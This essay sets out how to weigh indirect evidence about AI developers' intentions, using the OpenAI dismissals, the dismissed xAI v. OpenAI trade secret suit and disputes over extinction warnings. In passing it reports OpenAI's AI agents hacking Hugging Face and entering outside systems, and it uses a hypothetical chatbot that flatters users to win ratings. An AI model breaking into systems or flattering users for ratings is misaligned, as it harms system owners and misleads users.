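# Assessing contested claims about AI developers' intentions from indirect evidence

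## Why disputes about AI developers' intentions rest on indirect evidence

The companies that build advanced AI make most of their decisions in private, and outsiders often disagree about what those companies did and why. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Critics of the industry say that its leaders warn of human extinction to market their products. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, went to court alleging that his co-founders had planned to turn it into a business while they took his donations. Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow AI development. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,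 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the subscribers infer the pact largely from what the companies' leaders wrote in public.

Each of these is a contested claim, meaning a statement about what an AI developer intends, knew or did that is disputed by informed people. These disputes seldom end in a confession, so outsiders have to judge them on the evidence available to them, most of which bears only indirectly on the disputed fact.

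### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence, such as an order, an admission or an eyewitness account, states the disputed fact itself. Indirect evidence, which lawyers also call circumstantial, requires someone to infer that fact from things like timing, incentives or a pattern of conduct. Justia's *CACI No. 202. Direct and Indirect Evidence* (2003), an instruction for civil juries in California, uses the example of a jet plane. A witness who saw the plane cross the sky gives direct evidence that it flew past, while a witness who saw only its white trail gives indirect evidence. Under Justia's *CALCRIM No. 223. Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2006), jurors in California criminal trials may use either kind of evidence to find intent and other states of mind, and neither kind is necessarily more reliable.

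Indirect evidence leaves room for a rival explanation, one that fits the same evidence but makes the claim false. *1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model jury instruction from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, gives the example of a wet sidewalk. Someone who wakes up to one may conclude that it rained overnight, until he notices that a neighbour left a garden hose running.

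Alternative explanations for a company's actions are easy to overlook when one already distrusts the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. Some weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, calls the timing a "PR move". It also reports that an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director of this kind by late October. Even a board unconcerned with publicity would therefore have appointed someone around then, so the timing is little evidence for the accusation. The choice of a prominent safety expert is slightly stronger evidence, but a board that simply wanted to understand the hack might also have chosen him.

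Direct evidence is often worse than indirect evidence, even though it sounds better. Suppose a father comes home to find half a cake missing. His daughter says she never touched it, and her older brother says he ate it. Both statements are direct evidence. But the girl has chocolate on her sleeve, a stool stands under a shelf her brother can reach without one, and he has been at football practice all afternoon. Her denial is weak evidence because she would have made it whether or not she ate the cake, and his confession is a lie to protect her. The sleeve, the stool and the football practice are indirect evidence, but together they settle the matter, because anyone who wants to clear the girl has to explain away all three.

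There is plenty of direct evidence about the OpenAI dismissals, but all of it comes from the parties to the dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, presents both accounts. OpenAI said that the three dismissed employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three reply that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, reports being told that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". That statement would be close to an admission if it came directly from OpenAI, but here it comes from an employee the company dismissed.

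Koch also notes that OpenAI fired the researchers two days after its president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and that one of the three had been a point of contact for such an evaluator. The timing looks damning, but this evidence is indirect, and a company that had just agreed to admit evaluators through a formal channel might also become stricter about informal ones. Much depends on what the researchers shared, with whom and under which rules. By Koch's account, OpenAI repeated its charge without publishing evidence on these points. OpenAI is also making an accusation, so its claim about its former staff needs as much support as their claim about OpenAI.

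### Why direct evidence is scarce

Companies deliberate in meetings and messages that outsiders never see, and sometimes outsiders cannot even tell whose deliberations matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed nine developers about their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. Even with Google DeepMind's answers, the institute could not tell which body inside the company could halt a model's release independently of the executives. Koch reports that OpenAI refused to tell even members of Congress about further incidents in which its agents had got into outside systems, and that it kept at least one such incident quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman,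 said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," which left the reason for them open.

Trade secrecy also limits the direct evidence available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their finished models. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, though seldom in enough detail for others to repeat them.

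The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, because Wan and colleagues also revised their indicators and added companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI, that they had not scored before. Some of the change is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. A low score can also have a more mundane cause than concealment. Six of the companies, including Anthropic and xAI, filed no transparency report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, and companies that do file a report score considerably higher. Even a perfect score would leave most questions of motive open, since the indicators cover data, hardware, models and their use. Users who complained that Anthropic had quietly degraded its Claude models had little evidence beyond the models' answers.

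People who know what an AI developer intends are often under contract to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They wrote that whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks in question were not yet illegal. California has since passed a law with protections for AI whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of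 Whistleblower Protections*). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but discounted them because Meta actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement.

Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in November 2026. Some of its London staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new employees. The staff want the restriction removed from existing contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, repeats one staff member's view that, whether or not the restriction is enforceable,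 "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

That remark is also a contested claim about a motive, drawn from the wording of a clause. A rival explanation is that lawyers drafted the clause years ago as routine protection and nobody had reason to revisit it. Neither explanation fits everything, since a company trying to intimidate staff had little reason to drop the clause for new hires, and a company that had merely forgotten it could have deleted it once staff complained. Whatever Google's reason, a researcher who fears the clause will not come forward with direct evidence about anything, which leaves everyone else without that evidence.

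Legal risk also limits what companies and former employees say about motives. A company that expects to be in court over a dismissal or a security breach has good reason to say as little as possible, because the other side can use any statement about its motives. Lawyers will give much the same advice to an innocent company as to a guilty one, so a refusal to comment is poor evidence of guilt. Dismissed employees, who may be negotiating a settlement or preparing a claim, have similar reasons to be careful about what they say.

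A developer sometimes has no single intention to discover. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recounts that senior management insisted Google would not sign a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google then signed one without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The managers may have lied, but they may equally have believed what they said and been overruled by people above them, or spoken before anyone had decided. The essay's evidence is consistent with all three explanations. Public statements also show differing views within Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said at a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute collected both remarks, and either could be quoted as evidence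 of what Google believes about AI risk.

A developer's leaders may not know how its systems are used. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. If that is true, even a full and honest interview with him would not have revealed how it was used.

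### Who judges, and what a mistake costs

People with very different powers judge AI developers' intentions. A court can compel documents and testimony. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on conditions, and they can ask whether it has kept to them. Journalists depend on what people will share with them. The Washington Post's DeepMind story rested on one employment contract and interviews with two current workers, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Employees judge their own managers when they decide whether to stay. Analysts on internet forums, where much of the detailed argument about AI companies takes place, work almost entirely from public material.

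Evaluators also rely on judgment, and they may have a stake in the result. The seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how those companies behave. That is an inference from conduct, and it may well be right. But companies also earn credit in the institute's index for answering its survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

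Another OpenAI case shows that a wrong judgement does harm in either direction. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. It would be about as hard for OpenAI to prove that it did not retaliate.

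If the public believes her and she is wrong, OpenAI gets an undeserved reputation for punishing people who protect children, and people dismiss another employee's genuine grievance as a pretext. If the public believes OpenAI and the company is lying, she has lost her job and her good name for doing her work, and a colleague who notices the next hazard has learned to keep quiet.

Misjudging a developer's intentions can also harm people outside the dispute. A company that sees critics turn each disclosure into an accusation will disclose less, and repeated false accusations make a true one easier to dismiss. Wrongly clearing a company rewards it for hiding things and may leave regulators and customers relying on safeguards that do not exist. How much each mistake matters depends on how the judgment will be used. A regulator can open an inquiry on a suspicion too weak for a newspaper to report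 as fact.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

Two ideas from probability help determine how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an explanation before considering that evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true.

Take the wet sidewalk again, in a dry month when it rains on one night in ten. The prior for rain is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Rain would certainly wet the sidewalk. Without rain, let the chance of a wet sidewalk, from a hose or a street cleaner, be 1 in 20. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 1/20, which is 20. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

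(1 : 9) × 20 = 20 : 9, or a probability of about 69%.

Although the evidence was strong, there is still nearly a one in three chance that it did not rain. If the cars across the street are also wet, and a hose or street cleaner that wet the sidewalk would have wet them only one time in ten, this second observation has a ratio of 10 and raises the odds to 200 to 9, or about 96%. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, and the daughter's denial about the cake was close to this.

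In a rainy month, with a prior of 50%, the wet sidewalk alone would have raised the probability of rain to about 95%. Two people can therefore see the same evidence, agree on how strong it is and still reach very different conclusions. This happens constantly in arguments about AI companies. Someone who thinks that these firms often retaliate against critics will read a dismissal differently from someone who thinks that they rarely do, and both may be reasoning well. They disagree about the prior, and would do better to argue about that. Nobody has data on corporate motives as good as the data on rain, so any numbers in such a case are rough estimates, useful mainly for showing where two people disagree.

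Anyone judging a contested claim first has to specify who allegedly intended what, and when. They then need to put the claim in its strongest form, so that they don't reject a sound suspicion because it was badly worded, before collecting the evidence and reading it in context. Next, they need to weigh whether the evidence better supports the claim or its rival explanations. Promises, policies and public statements need separate treatment, because companies write them knowing that outsiders will read them. Before stating a conclusion, the person judging the claim has to test it against the best objections. They should then state it with a degree of confidence that fits the evidence and remains open to revision if new evidence appears.

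## Stating the claim: who intended what, and when

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 say the company puts corporate interests before safety. Hardly any evidence could confirm or refute that accusation as it stands, because a defender could list OpenAI's safety projects, a critic could list its rushed launches, and both might be accurate. A narrower claim is that the executives who approved the dismissals wanted to stop the three from talking to outside safety organisations. This claim specifies people, an act, a purpose and a rough date, so an investigator knows where to look. If it is true, employees who shared similar material with, say, a business partner probably kept their jobs. If OpenAI fired the three for mishandling information, as it says, those employees should have been disciplined too.

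Refuting the narrow claim would clear OpenAI of one bad motive for one decision. The researchers' broader complaint about the company's priorities could still be fair.

### Purpose, knowledge, foresight, recklessness and negligence

People use "intended" for several different states of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under the Code, someone knowingly causes a result if they are practically certain that their act will cause it. For AI developers, it is useful to separate knowing a fact from foreseeing a side effect, because a company can know that its product has a defect and honestly expect the defect to hurt nobody.

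Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that flatters people, telling them that their business plans are brilliant. Its engineers trained it on users' ratings, and users give high ratings to flattery. The managers who approved the release could have been in any of these states of mind:

| State of mind | What it would mean here | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | They wanted the chatbot to flatter, because flattered users come back | An instruction to reward flattery |
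| Knowledge | They knew from a test report that the finished chatbot flattered people | The report, and proof that they read it before the release |
| Foresight of a side effect | They wanted better ratings and expected flattery to come with them | A planning memo that lists flattery among the costs |
| Recklessness | They knew of a serious risk of flattery and released the chatbot without checking | A warning from staff, followed by a cancelled test |
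| Negligence | The problem never occurred to them, though a competent developer would have looked for it | Well-known research on flattery, and no sign that anyone inside discussed it |

Purpose and foresight are the hardest to tell apart, since the managers expect flattery in both cases. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) points out that people work to bring about what they intend and adjust their plans if it fails to happen, but don't do this for side effects. So one can ask what the managers would have done if the chatbot hadn't flattered anyone. They would have sent it back to the engineers if they had wanted flattery, but would have been pleasantly surprised if they had merely expected it.

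A claim about intent also needs a date, because intentions can change. Managers who did not know in March that the chatbot flattered people may know by May, after a month of complaints. If they then keep it running because usage has gone up, they have adopted a purpose they did not have at release, and the claim "The company meant its chatbot to flatter people" became true only in May.

Critics sometimes allege that a company intended harm when they could instead prove that it recklessly ignored a warning, which may be nearly as bad. The company can then show that nobody wanted the harm, which is usually true, and avoid addressing the warning.

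### How readily people see intention

Experiments suggest that people call harmful side effects intentional even when nobody was trying to cause them. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one, a vice-president tells the company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped the environment intentionally.

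In both stories, the chairman foresees the effect on the environment and is indifferent to it. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people for *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large replication project, and found a bigger difference than the original study had. Participants rated their agreement that the chairman acted intentionally on a seven-point scale, and the average was about 5.3 for the harm story and about 2.2 for the help story.

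Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally, in which case the people in the park were using the word correctly. Others think the wish to blame the chairman distorted their answers. Either way, "the company intentionally harmed its users" is risky to write, because the writer may mean that the company foresaw the harm and didn't care, while the reader understands that the company planned to harm users.

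Knobe told his participants what the chairman knew and wanted, but in disputes about AI companies people have to guess. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset studied a situation closer to this in *It's No Accident* (2008). She showed people sentences about acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which they were. The half who had to answer under time pressure called significantly more of the acts intentional. In a second study she asked people to describe such acts in their own words, without reminding them that an accident was possible. They gave more intentional interpretations, even for typical accidents like breaking a vase. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need some effort to override the assumption.

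Rosset's conclusion is less secure than Knobe's result. *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) reports evidence against such a default. The wording may also explain part of the effect, since an English speaker who says "he set the house on fire" would normally add that it was an accident if it was. But headlines about AI companies have the same subject-verb-object form as Rosset's sentences, and a hurried reader will probably take "Anthropic degraded Claude" to describe a decision. Adding "by accident" or "in order to save money" makes it obvious that the headline supports neither.

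### When an intention belongs to the organisation

Companies act through people, and those people often want different things. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French located a company's intentions in its decision structure, which consists of its chain of responsibility and the rules that determine which decisions count as the company's own. If a board approves a plan under its usual rules, the plan is the company's, even if some directors voted against it.

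Most decisions never reach a board, so whether a decision reflects the company's intention depends largely on who had the authority to make it. A recruiter who offers a candidate a salary is doing what the company appointed her to do. If she also tells him to bring his employer's source code, she may be acting on her own. A court might still hold the company liable for what she did in the course of her job, but that would settle who pays and would not show that the company wanted the code.

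A company can also adopt an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Suppose the recruiter's managers find out about the code and pass it to their engineers instead of deleting it. The company now intends both the acquisition and the use of the code, but only from the day the managers found out.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the most influential philosophical account of such cases, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group is an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that can differ from those of its members. Suppose a developer has a safety board of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose policy is to release a model only if it is safe with respect to both hacking and biological weapons. Ana thinks it is safe on both counts, Ben is worried only about biological weapons, and Chloe is worried only about hacking. Two of the three think the model is safe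 on each count, but two of the three, Ben and Chloe, oppose the release.

If the board votes on each risk separately and then applies its policy, it will release a model that most of its members think it should hold back. An outsider who interviewed all three members privately would get the board's position wrong. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. If a voting rule treats all members and all questions alike, and settles each question only by the votes on that question, it cannot always give consistent answers. So a group that wants to be consistent must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject.

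Lars Moen objects in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that this leaves out strategic voting. Ben can predict how the votes will turn out. If he votes that the model is unsafe on hacking, which he doesn't believe, he blocks the release. The minutes will then show that the board found a hacking risk, although two of its three members think there is none. Anyone who treats the board as a single mind will misunderstand why it acted, because only Ben's plan explains the vote.

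Moen's objection matters a great deal for evidence, whether or not groups really have minds. Minutes and official reasons are good evidence of what a company decided but weaker evidence of why. Claims about the company's decision are separate from claims about the aims of the people who shaped it, and a document that proves one may provide little evidence for the other.

### xAI v. OpenAI

A lawsuit between two AI developers depended on this difference between a company and the people around it. In September 2025 xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI over trade secrets. According to the complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenAI was "targeting those individuals with knowledge of xAI's key technologies and business plans" and inducing them to break their confidentiality duties.

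xAI pointed to eight employees who had left at around the same time. One engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device. Both had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The case was thinner for the other six. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that two had kept work chats on their own devices, one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI, and two had simply changed jobs.

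xAI was making several claims at once. The first was that employees took its secrets, for which it had fairly detailed evidence. It also claimed that OpenAI encouraged them to do so and that OpenAI obtained or used the secrets, for which it had very little. The order in which xAI told the story made this gap easy to miss. xAI alleged that the recruiter sent Li a link to a "cloud storage location" and that the next day Li uploaded the source code to the cloud. Read quickly, that sounds like a delivery. But as OpenAI pointed out in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI never alleged that Li put the code in the place the link led to. He put it in his own account, and OpenAI says that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits.

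Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (quoted in Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, 2026). xAI's lawyers had argued that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations was enough when considered together (Atkins, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*, 2026). Lin did consider them together, and accepted for the sake of argument that several employees had taken files while moving to OpenAI and that two of them had been messaging the same recruiter. She still found no plausible inference that OpenAI had encouraged them. A company that was merely hiring from a competitor would also have recruited several people in one summer, probably through the same recruiter. Eight such departures are not evidence of inducement if each is about as likely without it.

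Lin let xAI try again, and its new complaint in March was much narrower. It focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. As a motive, xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its next version of ChatGPT "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning and wanted the training techniques that Li understood (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). This claim was better than the first because it named an occasion and described something OpenAI's own staff allegedly did.

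xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers "knew or had reason to know" that Li was revealing secrets, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeking to minimize its wrongdoing, x.Ai tells US judge* (2026). That phrase covers two quite different accusations. Engineers who knew were knowingly accepting stolen information, while engineers who only had reason to know may just have been careless. Trade secret law allows a plaintiff to rely on either, but a newspaper reader who wants to know whether OpenAI is dishonest should care which it was.

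In June Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that asking a candidate about previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and does not, on its own, suggest that OpenAI induced him to reveal anything confidential (MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the order). The alleged motive did not help xAI much either, because nearly every AI company would like to know how its competitors train their models, including the many that never steal anything.

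### Could only discovery have produced the evidence?

xAI had an answer to the complaint that it lacked evidence. At the hearing in February, as Daily Journal reports, its lawyers said that they could not have proof of OpenAI urging anyone to steal until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. This is a serious argument. If an OpenAI manager told a recruiter to get hold of Grok's source code, the message is on OpenAI's computers, and a court that demands such evidence before it allows discovery will miss some real thefts.

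Outsiders have an especially hard time telling whether an AI company has used stolen code, as *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains. The theft of a customer list becomes apparent when the competitor starts calling the customers, but a stolen training method may have no visible effect on a chatbot. A sudden improvement also proves little, because AI companies release better models so often.

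But the same analysis describes a case in which outside evidence was enough to win a preliminary injunction. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued AllRide, a competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, but its expert testified that AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it showed in public only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof, where WeRide's code would need it to be. Finding similar evidence would have been harder for xAI, but possible in principle.

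That evidence concerned use, whereas evidence of encouragement would more likely be in messages. xAI had evidently seen some messages, because its complaint described one that the recruiter sent Li on Signal. Nothing it cited contained a request to bring code. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since a careful recruiter would have made such a request by phone.

xAI's early success against Li also made its case against OpenAI harder. It obtained a court order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. As Beck Reed Riden notes, this left no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used what he took. When xAI later asked for six months to investigate, Lin refused and said that it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).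 Her rule has a good reason behind it. If suspicion alone were enough for discovery, any company could read a competitor's internal messages whenever an employee moved between them.

xAI's reply explains why evidence might be missing, but it does not make the claim more probable, because an innocent OpenAI would also have had no incriminating messages to show. The dismissals do not prove OpenAI innocent either, because Lin ruled only on xAI's allegations and held no trial on what happened. OpenAI wrote in its motion that discovery would "show unequivocally" that Li's presentation never took place, but the dismissal left that untested too. A fair summary is that xAI presented substantial allegations against two former employees but no good evidence that OpenAI encouraged them.

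OpenAI made its own claim about purpose when it called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment". It can point to his other lawsuits, including one over its origins as a nonprofit that he lost before a jury in May 2026. But a company that believes an engineer has copied its entire source code has an ordinary reason to sue, and bringing a weak case does not prove malice.

### Does Anthropic want AI to make humanity's decisions?

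Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its story.

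People in this argument are often discussing different claims. "Some Anthropic employees favour handing decisions to AI" is true if a handful of them do, and Amodei's denial has no bearing on it. Whether Amodei favours it depends on what he has said and done, and his employees' opinions are weak evidence about that. Whether Anthropic favours it depends on what the people with authority to set company policy have decided. Anthropic said that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. If it does, that is evidence about company policy, though a company could train its current models this way and still hope to hand over power later.

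The verb matters too, because someone can predict that people will hand over decisions without recommending it. A worried critic of AI might make the same prediction. Amodei also distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Someone can support self-driving cars, which make life-critical decisions every second, without wanting AI to run a country. His past remarks are good evidence against him only if they were about something closer to governing.

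Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge. Like Amodei's remarks, theirs should be treated as statements by individual executives. Only decisions by OpenAI or Meta would show that the company shares the view.

### A template

A well-stated claim can usually fit into a sentence of this form:

> During *this period*, *these people*, acting for *this organisation* under *this authority*, did *this* in order to bring about *that*.

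A writer making a weaker claim can replace "in order to bring about" with "knowing that", "expecting that", "despite a known risk that" or "without checking whether". If the people are unknown, the writer should say so ("someone at OpenAI with power over hiring"), because naming the company instead turns a guess about one person into a claim about everyone who works there.

xAI's final case would read: "In July 2025, OpenAI engineers interviewing Xuechen Li on the company's behalf asked him to present his past work in order to obtain xAI's confidential training methods." The rival explanation is the same sentence with a different ending: "in order to judge whether to hire him, and for which team". Proof that the engineers asked about his work would therefore support both equally. Better evidence would be whether they asked other candidates the same questions, whether they pressed Li for details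 after he said something was confidential, and whether their notes went to the hiring committee or to the people training the next model.

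## Building the strongest version of the claim, and how this misleads

A steelman is the strongest version of a claim or argument that an analyst can build, whether or not anyone has put it that way. The name plays on "straw man", a weak version that someone sets up in order to knock it down. A court rules only on the case that a plaintiff brings, so when Judge Lin dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI, xAI had to write a better one. Someone who wants to know what happened can repair a badly put accusation themselves and test the repaired version.

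For a contested claim about an AI developer, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Collect the versions of the claim that people actually hold, in their own words.
2. Drop the parts that are false and the parts that the claim doesn't need.
3. Keep the part that made people care, so that the claim would still matter if it were true.
4. Add the best evidence for it, including evidence that its supporters have missed.
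5. Write down what the claim predicts that its denial does not.
6. Build the strongest version of the denial, with the same effort.

An analyst can easily cut too much from a claim. Each cut makes the claim harder to refute, and an analyst who keeps cutting will end up with something like "AI companies think about their interests before they speak", which is certainly true but was never in dispute.

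### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Several people who write about AI risk think steelmanning usually does harm. They prefer the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Someone passes Caplan's version if they can state a view so well that its holders mistake the statement for one of their own.

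Rob Bensinger argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but a bad habit in ordinary disagreements. What another person believes is a matter of fact, so someone who substitutes a more sensible belief gets it wrong, and then finds it harder to see where the person made a mistake or why they act as they do. Bensinger criticizes "charity" more strongly, because people use the word both for being friendly to someone and for having accurate beliefs about them. Appeals to charity also protect bad claims, since anyone who points out that a claim is absurd is likely to be called uncharitable.

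Bensinger quotes two allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, wrote that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication". He sees a use for it when someone has seen only a garbled version of a view, such as a newspaper's account of AI, and doesn't want to dismiss the real view along with it. But he thinks that a steelman is usually weaker than what its target would have said, and that it is false to pretend someone has a good argument when they don't. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

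Zack Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that Bensinger has it backwards. Davis is usually more interested in the world than in other people's opinions of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to. If repairing a flawed criticism of his ideas would expose a real weakness, he wants to repair it, because he would learn nothing from rebutting the flawed version. Programmers do this whenever they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his ideological Turing test first, since that would make it harder for them to tell him he is wrong.

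Davis concedes that people sometimes "improve" an argument into a worse one, and that the test is then the right remedy. He would also ask for it when he suspects that someone isn't honest about their motives. If a person keeps misrepresenting him, he can ask them to repeat his view in their own words, and either the discussion recovers or it becomes obvious they don't want to try.

Much of this dispute goes away once we know what the analyst wants to find out. A commenter on Davis's essay suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people. A commenter on Bensinger's essay gives the example of a philosophy paper that attacks another paper. Readers mostly want to know whether the attacked paper's conclusion is correct, so a good argument close to a bad one is worth answering even if nobody has made it.

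Claims about motives are awkward to assess because they are positions about people. "Anthropic's leaders exaggerate the danger of AI to sell shares" could be true even if everyone who says so argues badly, so steelmanning suits it. But the rival explanation has to describe what Anthropic's leaders were really thinking, and steelmanning their thoughts would be a mistake. An analyst who asks what a wise and decent executive could have meant by a warning will always find an answer, but will learn nothing from it about the executives who issued the warning. To describe their thinking, the analyst needs the skill that the ideological Turing test measures, which is giving someone's reasons as that person would give them, including the bad ones.

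The test has a serious limit here because the people who hold the view also mark the answers. If a company is hiding its motive, its markers will reject an accurate account of that motive and accept a flattering one. Passing therefore shows only that the analyst understands the view the company professes. That is still useful, because the analyst can then work out what someone who held that view would do, and notice when the company does something else.

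### Are warnings of extinction marketing?

In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had filed preliminary applications to go public. At about the same time, both warned that AI might soon design its own successors with little human help. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain, and OpenAI predicted it by March 2028. Both also raised the idea of slowing AI development through international coordination. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) collects reactions from critics, who make surprisingly different accusations.

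Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of frightening people into regulation that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. Meredith Whittaker, head of the messaging app Signal, objects that the real danger is already here, in lost jobs and surveillance. Her point could stand even if the companies' motives were pure. The protest movement Stop AI calls the companies' commitments empty, but that criticism doesn't address whether the danger is real.

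The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes another version of the claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It argues that AI companies escape regulation by talking about future harms, which distracts politicians from present ones. It compares the companies to the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

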